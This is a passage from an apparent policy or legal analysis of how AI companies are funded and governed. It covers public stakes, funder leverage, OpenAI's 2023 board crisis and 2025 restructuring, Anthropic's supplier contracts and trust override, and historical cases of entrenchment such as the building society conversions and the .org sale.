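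At the time of the talks, the White House was deciding when OpenAI could release its most powerful models widely. If blocking a release reduced the company's value by a tenth, a government with a 5 percent stake would lose about $4.3 billion, a small sum for the Treasury. The loss would matter more politically if households held the shares in personal accounts, an option Axios mentions, because millions of voters would see their savings fall. Zuckerman, in *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?*, suspects that the companies may want a public shareholder partly as insurance against regulation.

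A passive stake would give the public money but no say in how the company is run. Wilkins and Tucker (2026), in *How Public Equity Can Promote a Revived American Democracy*, argue that critics of public stakes overlook their civic benefits. Those benefits probably depend on which rights come with the shares.

Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed that the government take a much larger stake and use its votes. His bill, introduced in June 2026, would impose a one-time 50 percent tax, payable in shares, on companies with at least $200 million in annual AI revenue. Companies that also have other businesses would have to separate them from their AI business. A seven-member commission would manage the fund. The president would nominate its members from a list provided by Congress, the Senate would confirm them, and no more than four could come from one party. According to the bill's summary, *American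 A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, one member would represent labour, and others would represent AI safety, privacy and public safety. However, workers would not choose the labour member, so the commission would consist of political appointees rather than representatives of those groups.

Owning half the equity would not necessarily give the public equal power. At Anthropic, half of the ordinary Class A shares would carry just under 25 percent of the general vote, and the founders' special share would still carry 50.1 percent. The summary does not explain how the tax would apply to a class that has only one share. In *The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies*, Sanders also calls for equal government representation at each company, which would matter more than the shares if the public directors had full votes.

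The bill's annual payments could also reduce the fund's control over the companies. The fund would pay out 5 percent of its value each year, or about $350 billion from an estimated $7 trillion, enough for $1,000 per American. If the companies paid no dividends, the fund would probably have to sell shares to raise the money. Selling 5 percent of its holding every year would reduce a 50 percent stake to about 30 percent after ten years.

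The American Action Forum, a think tank that opposes the bill, objects that commissioners with the same goals would vote at every large AI company, which could lead rivals to coordinate instead of compete. The bill forbids this, but the rule would be hard to enforce. Coordination on prices would be undesirable, but coordination on safety might be desirable because it would stop one laboratory from releasing what another had held back. A law could explicitly permit coordination on safety and leave prices to each company's other directors. Roll Call (2026) considered the bill unlikely to pass while Republicans controlled Congress.

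### AI models built by public and cooperative projects

Governments and researchers have also built AI models without buying into a company. From 2021 to 2022, the AI company Hugging Face coordinated more than 1,000 volunteer researchers from dozens of countries in a project called BigScience. The French state supplied computing time worth about €3 million on Jean Zay, a public supercomputer near Paris.

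The volunteers divided into working groups that chose the training data, designed the model and wrote an ethical charter. Their model, BLOOM, had 176 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. It handled 46 human languages and 13 programming languages, and anyone could download it under a licence that forbade certain harmful uses. Contributors gained real influence over the model by working on it, but people who would be affected by BLOOM and lacked the time or expertise to join had no vote.

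Switzerland's Apertus had a more conventional structure. Two public universities, EPFL and ETH Zurich, developed it with the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre, mainly using public money and computers. In September 2025 they released versions with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters, along with the training methods and details of the data. The training text covered more than 1,000 languages. The universities' researchers made the technical decisions, acting as guardians rather than as representatives chosen by Swiss citizens. Many citizens may be content with that, since the French-speaking Swiss in the earlier survey trusted universities much more than technology companies.

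Both projects show that public institutions can build useful models without promising anyone a profit. Neither model matched the best commercial systems of its time, but the projects had far smaller budgets and other aims, such as openness and better coverage of neglected languages.

Once a model has been openly released, an emergency stop affects only the copies that the developer runs, not those that other people have downloaded. Stakeholders in an open project therefore need to vote before release. The public body that supplies the computing time is well placed to require this. It could withhold the last part of a grant until a panel of users and outside safety experts had approved publication.

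## Raising money without giving investors control

A public body can influence a project without a seat on its board by holding back part of a grant. Private funders can do the same to a company. Even when voting protections stop investors from replacing the directors, they can still make some decisions too expensive to carry out by withholding money.

### How funders gain influence without votes

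Investors who pay in instalments can see what the board does before they pay the next one. If they can also veto new share issues, a right venture investors usually negotiate, they can stop paying and then block the company from selling shares to other investors to replace the money.

Lenders gain influence through the terms of their loans. If a company breaches those terms, a lender can often demand immediate repayment or ask for something in return for waiting. When MPower, a student loan company, was close to a breach, its lenders obtained the right to most of its stock.

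A company that supplies a laboratory with computing power can threaten to cut off the servers, or insist on payment for capacity the laboratory no longer wants. If the supplier also develops AI, it can offer jobs to the laboratory's staff. Employees who own stock can add to the pressure.

### Hypothetical example: six months of cash

Suppose a laboratory has $6 billion in cash and spends $1 billion a month more than it earns. If a funder withholds its next payment, the laboratory will run out of cash in six months. Finding new investors might take four months, which would leave the directors about two months to decide whether to give in to the funder.

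The laboratory could cut spending, but long computing contracts limit how much it can cut. If $700 million of its $1 billion monthly spending is fixed, halving the rest lowers the total to $850 million and delays running out of money by only one month.

### Hypothetical example: five funding rounds

Suppose a laboratory's original owners raise money five times, and each time the new investors receive 15 percent of the enlarged company. The original owners keep 85 percent of their previous share in each round:

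$$0.85^5 \approx 0.44$$

They have 52 percent of the economic rights after the fourth round and 44 percent after the fifth. If the charter protects their votes, they can still elect the whole board.

However, the later investors now bear most of the cost of caution. If delaying a model for safety reduces the company's value by $10 billion, they lose $5.6 billion and the original owners lose $4.4 billion. The later investors cannot vote against the delay, but they can demand tougher terms in a sixth funding round or refuse to invest.

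### OpenAI's five days without Sam Altman

The crisis at OpenAI in November 2023 is the best test of what funders can do without formal control, because OpenAI's investors had almost none. A nonprofit controlled the limited liability company that ran OpenAI's business. The nonprofit's directors chose their own successors and, according to Fried and Reiter, appear to have had no obligation except to the mission of building safe AI that benefits humanity. Microsoft owned 49 percent of the company and had committed up to $13 billion, but had no seat on the board. Investors had received a written warning to view their money "in the spirit of a donation".

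At noon on Friday 17 November, Altman joined a video call with four of the board's six members and learned that he was losing his job as chief executive and his board seat. Greg Brockman, the chair, was not on the call and resigned in protest. The board announced that Altman had been "not consistently candid in his communications with the board", without giving examples. Microsoft heard the news only minutes before the public.

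Microsoft publicly promised to keep working with OpenAI but privately pressed for Altman's return. Thrive Capital and other investors also pressed for his return. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told the directors that their duty could not be to let the company die. One director replied that the company's destruction "could be consistent with the board's mission".

On Sunday the board replaced its first interim chief executive, Mira Murati, with Emmett Shear, who used to run the streaming site Twitch. Microsoft then announced that Altman and Brockman would lead a new AI research team there and assured OpenAI's employees that they could have jobs too. By Monday, 700 of the 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft unless the directors resigned and Altman came back. The signers included Murati and Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, who as a director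 had helped remove Altman and now publicly regretted it.

Many employees also had money at stake in a pending sale of their shares to outside investors. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* reports that investors were pulling out of such sales and considering whether to value OpenAI's equity at zero. After Altman's return, Thrive bought employees' shares in a deal that closed in February 2024 and valued the company at $80 billion, nearly three times its $29 billion valuation the year before.

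The board yielded on Wednesday 22 November and reinstated Altman as chief executive, though he did not rejoin the board until the following March. Sutskever, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley left the board, while Adam D'Angelo stayed and two new directors joined him. Microsoft gained the right to appoint a nonvoting observer.

### Amoral drift

*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* argues that financial interests overrode OpenAI's mission. It builds on Hart and Zingales, who use the term "amoral drift" for the tendency of listed companies to abandon their social commitments.

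In Hart and Zingales's model, a bidder offers to buy a responsible company and run it more profitably by causing harm. If the bidder offers $110 for shares worth $100 each, someone with 1,000 shares gains $10,000 by selling. That person may dislike the harm, but their small holding will almost certainly not decide the outcome, so they feel little responsibility for it. If enough shareholders reason this way, the bidder wins. Directors who foresee this adopt the harmful strategy themselves to keep control. Many directors also believe, often wrongly, that the law requires them to maximise the share price.

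Hart and Zingales's remedies, such as shares with extra votes and foundation-style boards, protect directors from shareholders. OpenAI's directors already had that protection, but the pressure on them came from OpenAI's "superstakeholders", its employees and Microsoft. Altman had once told an interviewer that OpenAI's work would be "effectively paralyzed" if Microsoft cut off its servers.

Startups pay employees in stock because they have little cash, and this changes how much risk employees want the company to take. Suppose launching a product has a 90 percent chance of doubling the company's value and a 10 percent chance of bankrupting it. An employee with only a salary has little to gain from the launch and might lose their job. An employee with $10 million of stock would gain $8 million on average. AI researchers also have less reason than most workers to fear bankruptcy, because other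 laboratories want to hire them.

### The case against OpenAI's board

Fried and Reiter draw nearly the opposite lesson. They worry that guardians may do too much as well as too little. If OpenAI's directors fired Altman to protect safety, the decision backfired, because he kept his job while Murati and Sutskever, whom Fried and Reiter count among the more safety-minded researchers, eventually left to start rival companies. They doubt that directors appointed by people with money at risk would have let this happen. They accept that the directors may have had other motives, including disliking Altman.

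The board weakened its position by not properly explaining its decision to remove Altman. The directors reportedly had specific complaints, including that they had learned of ChatGPT's release only after it happened. Employees knew Altman as their chief executive and had to decide whether to support him without hearing the board's reasons. If they had heard them, they might still have supported him, but they could have judged the complaints for themselves.

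The employees' letter does not show which account is right. People may have signed out of loyalty, concern for their stock or fear that the company would collapse, and signing became easier once most of their colleagues had done it. Money alone doesn't easily explain Sutskever's change of mind, since he presumably knew about the share sale when he voted to remove Altman. If employees had carried out their threat to leave for Microsoft, their OpenAI stock might have become nearly worthless, so the threat protected their wealth only if they did not have to act on it.

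Both accounts are partly right. A better explanation might have persuaded enough employees to stay, but it would not have given OpenAI its own servers or stopped Microsoft from hiring. The funders' leverage made any dismissal risky, but the board had done almost nothing to prepare for that risk. In 2024 Toner and McCauley argued in the *Economist* that AI companies must not govern themselves.

### Anthropic's suppliers as funders

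Anthropic went public in November 2026 without selling a majority of the votes. Anthropic (2026) reports gross proceeds of $93.5 billion from the offering, of which the company received $91.6 billion. It also sold $26 billion of non-voting Class N shares to seven technology companies: Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, Broadcom, AMD, Micron and TSMC Partners.

Some of these companies also have contracts that give them rights their shares do not. *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Zinner, 2026) gives the main terms for Google and Amazon, and *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) gives newer minimum payments. The main terms for Broadcom come from *Exclusive-Broadcom to lend Anthropic up to $42 billion to lease its chips*, a Reuters article published by KSL.

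| | Google | Amazon | Broadcom |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Further finance** | Up to $10 billion | Up to $15 billion | Up to $42 billion, for chip rent only |
| **Conditions** | Revenue targets and terms in computing contracts | Computing-capacity milestones, each releasing $5 billion | Rent due under the chip lease |
| **Anthropic's commitment** | At least $121.3 billion | At least $110 billion | $125.2 billion over five years |

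Google's revenue targets could affect Anthropic's safety decisions even if Google never mentioned safety. If Anthropic held back a model and its revenue over the previous 12 months fell below a target, Google could defer the funding tied to that target. Anthropic says it has historically exceeded the targets, but Rijo notes that it redacted the figures in the contracts it filed, so outsiders cannot tell by how much.

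Amazon had invested $18 billion in Anthropic by June 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic S-1 Shows Google’s $10 Billion Option* (2026). Amazon's remaining funding is tied to Anthropic expanding its computing capacity, not to using it safely. The contracts cap Amazon's ownership at 12 percent and Google's at 14.99 percent, but each investor can waive its own cap. After the listing, Zinner put Amazon's stake at 14.6 percent and Google's at 13.4 percent.

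Anthropic must also make the minimum payments to Google and Amazon even if it uses less capacity than planned. It can end those contracts only if the supplier seriously breaches them and doesn't fix the breach. Payments fall due as the suppliers deliver capacity, so a late data centre would delay some of them. But if the board slowed down training, Anthropic would still have to pay for computers it no longer needed, which gives even cautious directors a reason to keep increasing sales.

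Anthropic never receives Broadcom's loans as cash, because each loan replaces rent that Anthropic owes Broadcom. Rijo reports that the interest rate is normally 9 percent and that interest is added to the debt every quarter. A $10 billion loan left for five years would grow to about $15.6 billion. Loans issued during a "breach period" carry 13 percent interest, and the same loan would grow to about $19 billion at that rate.

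Certain defaults could make much of the rent due immediately and also limit Anthropic's ability to borrow from Broadcom to pay it. Anthropic has put cash in a restricted account for Broadcom's benefit. It told investors that Broadcom's two roles create "potential conflicts of interest".

Broadcom would also lose a lot if it cut Anthropic off. Bank of America, Blackstone, Citi and Morgan Stanley (2026) announced a separate $63 billion deal in which a new company will buy Broadcom equipment and lease it to Anthropic. Broadcom will protect that company against a fall in the equipment's value, up to the amount of the senior debt. Anthropic may also become the largest customer of Broadcom's chip design business in 2027. Google would risk a stake worth about $200 billion if it cut Anthropic off.

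Anthropic is also in a stronger position than the hypothetical laboratory with six months of cash. Mowshowitz put its funds at $131 billion in October, before the offering and private sale raised about $117 billion more after costs. Together, these funds would cover more than three times the roughly $70.7 billion in commitments that Zinner reports fall due in the 12 months from the end of September, although Anthropic's longer-term commitments total roughly $900 billion. Zinner cautions that the contracts do not show that any supplier has used its rights to pressure Anthropic.

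Anthropic also depends on the cloud companies for sales. Their online marketplaces supplied 48 percent of its revenue in the first half of 2026, up from 11 percent in 2023, according to EconoTimes. A cloud company could reduce that income by promoting a rival's model, without breaking a loan agreement or casting a vote.

### What non-voting shares prevent

Non-voting shares give funders no power to elect or remove directors, so Google could double its Class N holding without gaining a vote for any board seat. They also limit how much control a company gives up when it urgently needs money and might otherwise have to give new investors board seats.

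The seven technology companies paid $83 a share for stock without votes, the same price the public paid for stock with votes. Investors usually want a discount for giving up votes, but Anthropic's founders already had a majority of the votes, so the public's votes were not worth much. The technology companies may also have valued their business with Anthropic more than a vote.

According to Anthropic's prospectus, Class N holders can vote only on the few matters where the law requires it. Google and Amazon own enough stock to sue over the directors' balancing duty. Non-voting shareholders can also refuse to invest again.

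### Capped returns

OpenAI's investors originally agreed to cap their profits at 100 times their investment, with any surplus going to the nonprofit. Someone who invested $10 million could make up to $1 billion.

A cap on investors' returns can make them less eager to gamble. Suppose they can choose between a guaranteed $5 billion and a one-in-ten chance of $100 billion. Without a cap, the gamble is worth $10 billion on average. If their return is capped at $10 billion, the gamble is worth only $1 billion on average, and they should prefer the guaranteed payment. But a cap of 100 times the original investment is so high that it leaves most of the usual pressure for profit in place.

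A cap also lasts only as long as funders accept it. SoftBank, the Japanese investment group, made new funding conditional on OpenAI replacing its capped company with an uncapped one, according to Fried and Reiter. OpenAI removed the cap when it restructured in 2025. SoftBank could bring this about without a board seat because OpenAI needed its money.

### Other sources of money

| Source | Pressure it reduces | Pressure that remains |
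|---|---|---|
| **Many small funders** | One investor's threat to withhold money | All of them may lose confidence at once |
| **Member fees** | Demands for a high return | Large members may threaten to leave |
| **Public grants** | Demands for profit | Politicians may attach conditions |
| **Endowment** | The need to keep raising money | Its investments may lose value |
| **Shared computing** | A supplier's power to cut off one laboratory | Whoever allocates computing time can favour some users |

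Raising $10 billion from a million people would take $10,000 from each, and no single investor could then threaten the laboratory by leaving. But in Hart and Zingales's model, small shareholders with votes might sell to a harmful bidder, so a laboratory that raises money this way should also protect its board from a takeover.

Member fees suit the medical-notes developer owned by twenty hospitals. If the hospitals split a budget of $10 million a year equally, each pays $500,000, and the developer loses only 5 percent of its income if one leaves. If one large hospital group paid half the budget, it could get its way by threatening to leave, even when the other members voted against it. The members could prevent this by capping each member's contribution and requiring a year's notice before leaving.

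Public grants can pay for work that nobody expects to be profitable. McDonnell and Rozenshtein suggest that governments could also favour companies with strong safety governance when awarding contracts, or give them access to patents and trade secrets held by a separate organisation. This would help them compete with rivals that attract investors more easily. However, a government may take shares in return for money a company had expected as a grant, as happened with Intel.

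An endowment gives its owner the most independence, but few laboratories could afford one. If a laboratory spends $12 billion a year and can safely withdraw 4 percent of its endowment annually, it needs $300 billion. The endowment should also be diversified, because if it is mostly the laboratory's own stock, its managers will lose money whenever they support an expensive safety decision.

Several smaller laboratories could instead share a data centre. They would still need rules to stop the operator or the largest user from cutting off a critic's access. For example, each laboratory could receive a fixed number of computing hours for two years, which an independent panel could withdraw only for a serious breach.

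### Staff pay and funding contracts

None of these sources of money changes what employees gain from a risky launch. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* suggests paying them in shares whose number depends on the company's safety record, typically over three years. An outside body such as Anthropic's trust should measure safety, because whoever does so would have considerable power over employees' pay. Some dangers might appear only after the three years, and employees might hide accidents to protect their bonuses, so the measure should reward people for reporting problems early.

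A laboratory could also pay its staff more in cash and less in stock, if it could raise the cash without bringing in new investors who want it to take the same risks. The chapter describes two unusual kinds of debt that might help. One would be forgiven if the company met its social goals. The other would charge low interest but convert into shares if the founders abandoned the mission, which would reduce everyone else's stake. It would be hard to find enough lenders who care about the mission and would accept these terms.

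A laboratory that depends on large funders should negotiate contractual protections before it needs their next payment. The contracts could specify that a delay ordered by its safety committee does not count as missing a revenue target, and that replacing the chief executive does not interrupt computing services. Funders might reasonably ask to limit any such delay to perhaps six months. A laboratory that spends $1 billion a month would then need at least $6 billion in reserve, beyond its ordinary cash, to be sure it could sustain a delay of that length.

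## Protecting the rules against amendment, sale and conversion

A laboratory with patient funders and a cautious board can lose both if someone rewrites the rules that put the board in charge. Lawyers call a rule *entrenched* when it is harder to change than an organisation's other rules. Entrenching a single clause rarely helps, because people can often find another way to do what it was meant to prevent.

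### Five ways to undo a structure

| Route | How stakeholders lose control | Main protection |
|---|---|---|
| **Amending the charter** | A majority deletes their seats or the mission | A separate vote for the protected class |
| **Moving assets** | The company sells or licenses its models to a new company with an ordinary board | An outside holder's veto over transfers |
| **Merging** | The merged company's charter replaces the old one | A class vote that expressly covers mergers |
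| **Reincorporating** | Another state's law gives them weaker rights | A class vote, or a regulator's consent |
| **Paying members to convert** | Members exchange their votes for shares or cash | An asset lock, so that members gain nothing |

The public benefit corporation (PBC) form has little built-in protection against removal. Until 2020, a Delaware company needed the votes of two-thirds of its shares to stop being a PBC. A simple majority is now enough unless the charter requires more. If a charter requires an 80 percent vote to change the mission, Delaware law also protects that requirement, so a simple majority cannot repeal it and then change the mission.

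A class vote is stronger because it does not depend on how other shareholders vote. If a trust owns the only share of its class, and the charter forbids changes to the mission without that class's consent, investors who hold every other vote still need the trust to agree.

A clause that protects rules by giving a class of shareholders a vote on changes has to mention mergers. In 1989 a Delaware court denied some of Warner Communications' preferred shareholders a class vote on the company's merger with Time, although the merger would replace their shares. In 1998 preferred shareholders of Avatex won a class vote because the company's charter covered changes made "by merger, consolidation or otherwise".

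Directors can also avoid the charter's rules without amending them, by moving the company's assets to another company. Delaware law requires a shareholder vote to sell substantially all of a company's assets. But if a laboratory licensed its best model to a new company, moved its researchers there and kept a profitable older business, a court might not treat that as such a sale. To cover these transfers, the charter could require an outside holder's consent before the company sells or exclusively licenses any model above a set level of capability.

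Reincorporating in another state can change rights that the charter never mentions. Tesla's shareholders voted in June 2024 to move the company's incorporation from Delaware to Texas, a few months after a Delaware judge struck down Elon Musk's pay package. In 2025 Texas allowed listed companies to set a minimum stake, of up to 3 percent of the stock, for shareholders who want to sue on the company's behalf, and Tesla chose the full 3 percent. At a company worth $1 trillion, that is $30 billion of stock. A laboratory that relies on shareholders to enforce its mission should give its mission body a veto over any such move.

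An *asset lock* reserves an organisation's property for its original purpose, or for a similar organisation, even if its owners change. Britain's community interest companies, for example, can transfer assets below market value only to a charity or another organisation with an asset lock, or for the benefit of the community they serve. The lock matters most when the people who could vote for a conversion would otherwise share the proceeds.

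### The building societies that paid their members to convert

British building societies take savings and lend them to home buyers. They belong to their savers and borrowers, who have one vote each. Over generations, the societies kept part of their profits as reserves that no individual member could withdraw. The Building Societies Act 1986 let members convert a society into a bank with shareholders, and conversion turned those reserves into shares that members could sell.

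Abbey National converted first, in 1989, and gave each member 100 free shares, worth £130 at the offer price. In 1997 Halifax, the biggest society, gave shares to more than seven million people. Its smallest allocation, 200 shares, was worth over £1,400 on the first day of trading, so someone with £100 in a savings account could make fourteen times that amount by voting yes.

People known as carpetbaggers then opened accounts at other societies, hoping for another windfall. Boards that wanted to stay mutual could not always prevent conversion. In 1999 a member of Bradford & Bingley put conversion to a vote against the board's wishes, and 62 percent of those voting supported it.

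Ten societies converted or sold themselves to other financial companies between 1989 and 2000. Six of them became listed banks, and none of the six is still independent.

| Society | Converted | What happened to the bank |
|---|---|---|
| **Abbey National** | 1989 | Santander bought it in 2004 |
| **Alliance & Leicester** | 1997 | Santander bought it in 2008 |
| **Halifax** | 1997 | It merged with Bank of Scotland in 2001, and Lloyds rescued the combined bank in 2009 |
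| **Northern Rock** | 1997 | Depositors rushed to withdraw their money in 2007, and the government nationalised it in 2008 |
| **Woolwich** | 1997 | Barclays bought it in 2000 |
| **Bradford & Bingley** | 2000 | The government took over its mortgages in 2008, and Santander bought its savings business |

Conversion helped some of these banks take more risk. Building societies must raise at least half their funds from members, whereas Northern Rock grew quickly by borrowing from financial markets and ran short of cash when those markets froze. But Dunfermline Building Society, which never converted, failed in 2009 after making bad commercial property loans. Abbey National lasted 15 years as an independent bank after converting.

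The remaining building societies protected themselves against conversion without restricting members' votes. From November 1997, Nationwide, the largest of them, required new members to assign any future conversion windfall to charity. Existing members kept their claims, so the protection grew slowly, and Nationwide only narrowly defeated a conversion proposal in 1998. Other societies adopted similar rules, and no building society has converted since 2000.

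The twenty hospitals that own the medical-notes developer could face the same temptation. If a buyer offered $200 million, each hospital would receive $10 million for giving up its vote. An asset lock could limit each hospital to the amount it had paid in and send the rest to medical research. The hospitals could still sell, but they would have little reason to unless they thought the buyer would run the developer better.

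### Who stopped the sale of .org

A sale can be a danger even when no members profit from it. In November 2019 the Internet Society, a nonprofit that supports the development of the internet, agreed to sell the Public Interest Registry to Ethos Capital, a new private equity firm, for $1.135 billion. The registry, also a nonprofit, ran the .org domain, which had more than 10 million web addresses, many of them belonging to charities. Ethos planned to turn the registry into a for-profit company.

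The charities worried about censorship, and also about higher prices because ICANN had removed the cap on .org fees in June. Ethos promised to limit increases to an average of 10 percent a year for eight years, but that could still raise a $10 fee to about $21. It also offered a "stewardship council" with a veto over some policies on free expression and personal data.

Stakeholders had chosen the Internet Society's board, but it still approved the sale because the proceeds would give the society an endowment. Local chapters, member organisations and the engineers who write internet standards each selected some of the trustees. The trustees represented people who cared about the internet in general, while the charities that paid for .org addresses had no seats of their own.

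ICANN stopped the sale in April 2020 by refusing its consent, which its contract with the registry required for a change of control. ICANN's board objected to replacing a nonprofit with a company that would answer to investors, and to the $360 million of debt the deal would place on the registry. ICANN held no shares in the registry and had no seat on its board, but the registry would have been worth little to Ethos without the contract.

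ICANN vetoed the sale after charities and members of Congress had campaigned against it for months. Two weeks before the decision, California's attorney general, Xavier Becerra, whose office supervised ICANN as a California nonprofit, also urged it to reject the sale. An outside veto works only if its holder is willing to use it, and ICANN might have been less willing without that pressure.

An AI project could copy this protection by depending on something that an outside body controls. For example, a university could own the rights to a model and license them to a company, with the licence ending if control of the company changes without the university's consent. The university should not receive a share of the sale price, or it would have the same reason to agree to a sale as the Internet Society's trustees had.

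### What OpenAI's nonprofit would have lost

In December 2024 OpenAI proposed to separate its nonprofit from its business. A public benefit corporation would run the business, while the nonprofit would own some of the corporation's shares and fund charitable work in health care, education and science. *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), by a group of critics called Not For Private Gain, compares that proposal with the earlier structure and with the settlement of October 2025.

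| | Earlier structure | December 2024 proposal | October 2025 outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Mission comes before profit** | Yes | No | Only on safety and security |
| **Nonprofit's control** | Direct control of management | None beyond a minority shareholder's rights | Appoints directors and can stop releases |
| **Nonprofit governs AGI** | Yes | No | No |
| **Nonprofit's financial stake** | About 2 percent, plus all profits above investors' caps | Reportedly $30 billion, or 9 to 19 percent | 26 percent, worth $130 billion, plus a warrant |

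OpenAI's earlier structure reserved control of artificial general intelligence (AGI) for the nonprofit. OpenAI defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work.

The proposal would also have ended most of the attorneys general's supervision of the business. They oversee charities, so they could examine how the nonprofit used its control over OpenAI. Without that control, they would have had little to examine, and only shareholders could have acted if the company ignored its mission.

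American states had approved similar exchanges before. When the nonprofit insurer Blue Cross of California became an investor-owned company in the 1990s, two new health foundations received more than $3 billion. This kind of asset lock preserves the value of charitable property but not the charity's control of the business. That may be a fair exchange for a health insurer, because its foundation can pay for health care in other ways. But OpenAI's nonprofit exists to make advanced AI safe and beneficial, and a foundation with $30 billion could not use that money to regain the power to stop its former company from releasing a dangerous model.

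### Who objected, and what changed

Some opponents objected that the nonprofit would receive too little, and others that it would lose control. In February 2025 Musk, who had co-founded OpenAI and now ran a rival, led a group that offered $97.4 billion for the nonprofit's controlling stake. OpenAI's board refused the offer, which was more than three times the reported value of the shares that the nonprofit would receive. In April former OpenAI employees, law professors and AI researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, published an open letter through Not For Private Gain. They asked the attorneys general of California and Delaware to keep the nonprofit in control, whatever price investors offered. A coalition of California charities had also asked for an investigation.

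In May 2025 OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would keep control after all. The attorneys general still had to negotiate what "control" would mean. They had considerable leverage because they could have gone to court to stop a misuse of charitable assets, and because OpenAI needed to finish restructuring to receive some of the money investors had promised.

Not For Private Gain counts 20 concessions in the final agreements, some of which protect the Foundation's powers over directors and releases against later changes. OpenAI must give the attorneys general 21 days' notice of any transaction that would narrow the nonprofit's rights, including a change of control or mission. Three weeks is little time to examine a deal worth hundreds of billions of dollars, but the attorneys general can hire experts at OpenAI's expense.

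The attorneys general also receive information before anything goes wrong. Senior executives must be available to meet their staff every quarter, and members of the Foundation's board must be available twice a year. Because the Foundation is a charity, the attorneys general could in principle intervene if the safety committee approved a dangerous release for commercial reasons, or if the Foundation kept directors who undermined the mission.

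This improves on the first proposal, as the critics accept, but it depends heavily on two elected officials, whose successors may be less interested in AI.

### What critics still reject

Not For Private Gain nevertheless argues that the outcome is contrary to OpenAI's charitable mission. Its main objection is that the nonprofit lost its special authority over AGI. Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology used to exclude AGI, so the nonprofit could have decided not to sell it. Under the new terms, the Foundation must rely on its general powers over directors and safety.

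The critics also want the mission to come before profit in decisions other than those about safety, such as lobbying. In deciding whether to campaign against a safety law that would reduce OpenAI's revenue, its directors could weigh shareholders' interests as usual, even though the law might affect public safety more than any single release.

Other objections concern who interprets the rules. Most of the company's directors must be independent, but the board decides who qualifies. The critics say some "independent" directors have ties to OpenAI through other businesses. The safety committee's powers must match its earlier practice, which a document from September 2024 apparently describes. OpenAI has not published that document, so outsiders cannot tell whether the committee has lost any of those powers.

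The attorneys general also made the company adopt the OpenAI Charter, a 2018 statement of principles. In it, OpenAI promises to stop competing with and start helping a safety-conscious project that comes close to building AGI before OpenAI does. But the promise is not in the certificate of incorporation, where it would have been harder to ignore.

The Foundation's warrant could affect its judgement about releases. It gives the Foundation extra shares if the company's share value rises at least tenfold within 15 years, which requires growth of about 16.6 percent a year. Not For Private Gain raises the concern that this will make the Foundation favour speed. The problem would be worst near the deadline. If the shares had reached 9.5 times their starting value with a year left, the Foundation could lose the entire warrant because of a long safety delay. A reward that increased gradually with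 the share price would at least avoid that sudden loss.

### Musk's lawsuit

Musk also challenged OpenAI's restructuring in court. He had given the nonprofit about $38 million in its early years, and argued that its leaders had broken a commitment to run it as a charity for the public's benefit.

In May 2026 a jury in Oakland, California, found that Musk had waited too long to sue. The jury's role was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted its finding and ruled against him. Musk said he would appeal. Because the case was decided on the statute of limitations, the verdict did not settle whether OpenAI's leaders had broken a promise to him.

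The case shows why donors are unreliable guardians of a mission. A donor has to notice the breach, have the legal right to sue and act in time. The donor may also be a competitor with other reasons for suing. Founders who want donors' conditions to last should write them into the charter and name an enforcer who is regularly told whether the organisation is meeting them.

### Anthropic's investor override

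Anthropic's original design for its Long-Term Benefit Trust let a large enough majority of shareholders amend the arrangement without the trustees' consent. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) describes this and two other ways to amend it. The trustees could agree on a change with the shareholders or, until the trust gained the power to elect most of the board, with the company's directors.

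The last method is an *investor override*, which Anthropic called "a kind of failsafe" against the trustees' actions. The majority of investors required to use it would increase over time, as the company gained experience with the trust and developed more powerful technology.

AI Lab Watch, a blog that monitors AI companies' safety practices, argued that the override might leave the trust powerless. Anthropic had not published the details or shown that the trust could do anything shareholders disliked. An override that a few large investors could use quickly would have made the trust's independence doubtful.

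According to loops, the charter in force in early October 2026 contained no such override. The trust's Class T share could become an ordinary share only if the trust agreed and large majorities of several shareholder classes approved. This led loops to infer that any override was in the unpublished trust agreement. Investors who could change or end the trust would not need to convert its share.

Press reports before the listing put the threshold for ending the trust's power to elect directors at 85 percent of the voting power, but it is not clear that this figure applies to the listed company. The cover pages of Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed two days before trading began, describe the power but give no threshold for ending it. The Reuters report published by KSL says the October filing provided for the Class T share to disappear or change hands,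 in order to "preserve long-term flexibility if circumstances change". Stokel-Walker adds that changing the structure takes substantial agreement from several parties. Anthropic therefore still planned for a future without the trust's share, but these accounts do not establish that investors alone can bring it about.

### What 85 percent would mean after the listing

Even if the threshold is still 85 percent, its effect depends on which shares count.

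| Votes that count | What it takes to end the trust | Who can prevent it |
|---|---|---|
| **The general vote, including Class F** | The founders' 50.1 percent, plus about 70 percent of the Class A vote | The founders' company alone |
| **One vote for every share with a claim on profits** | About 94 percent of the other shares if the founders, with about 10 percent, object | The founders with just over 5 percent from other holders |

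If the override is decided by the general vote, public investors cannot use it without the founders, because Class A shares never carry more than 49.9 percent of that vote. The founders could use it with enough Class A votes, including their own. A rule designed to protect investors from the trustees would then mainly help the founders remove the trustees.

If every share with a claim on profits counts equally, Amazon and Google could together block an override, even though their Class N shares normally have no vote. Neither could block one alone, because each holds less than 15 percent. The founders' influence under this rule would shrink as they gave away their shares.

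Turnout could matter more than either stake. If the threshold applies to all outstanding shares, not voting has the same effect as voting to keep the trust. Individual American investors usually vote about 30 percent of their shares, and institutions about 80 percent. If individuals owned 30 percent of the stock, turnout would be about 65 percent, which would fall short of the threshold even if every vote cast were for ending the trust. The same votes would end the trust if the threshold applied only to votes cast.

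Directors would still owe the PBC balancing duty if the trust disappeared or, as KSL reports, if someone with no commitment to the mission acquired the Class T share. But whoever chose the directors would strongly influence how they applied that duty.

### Removing bad guardians

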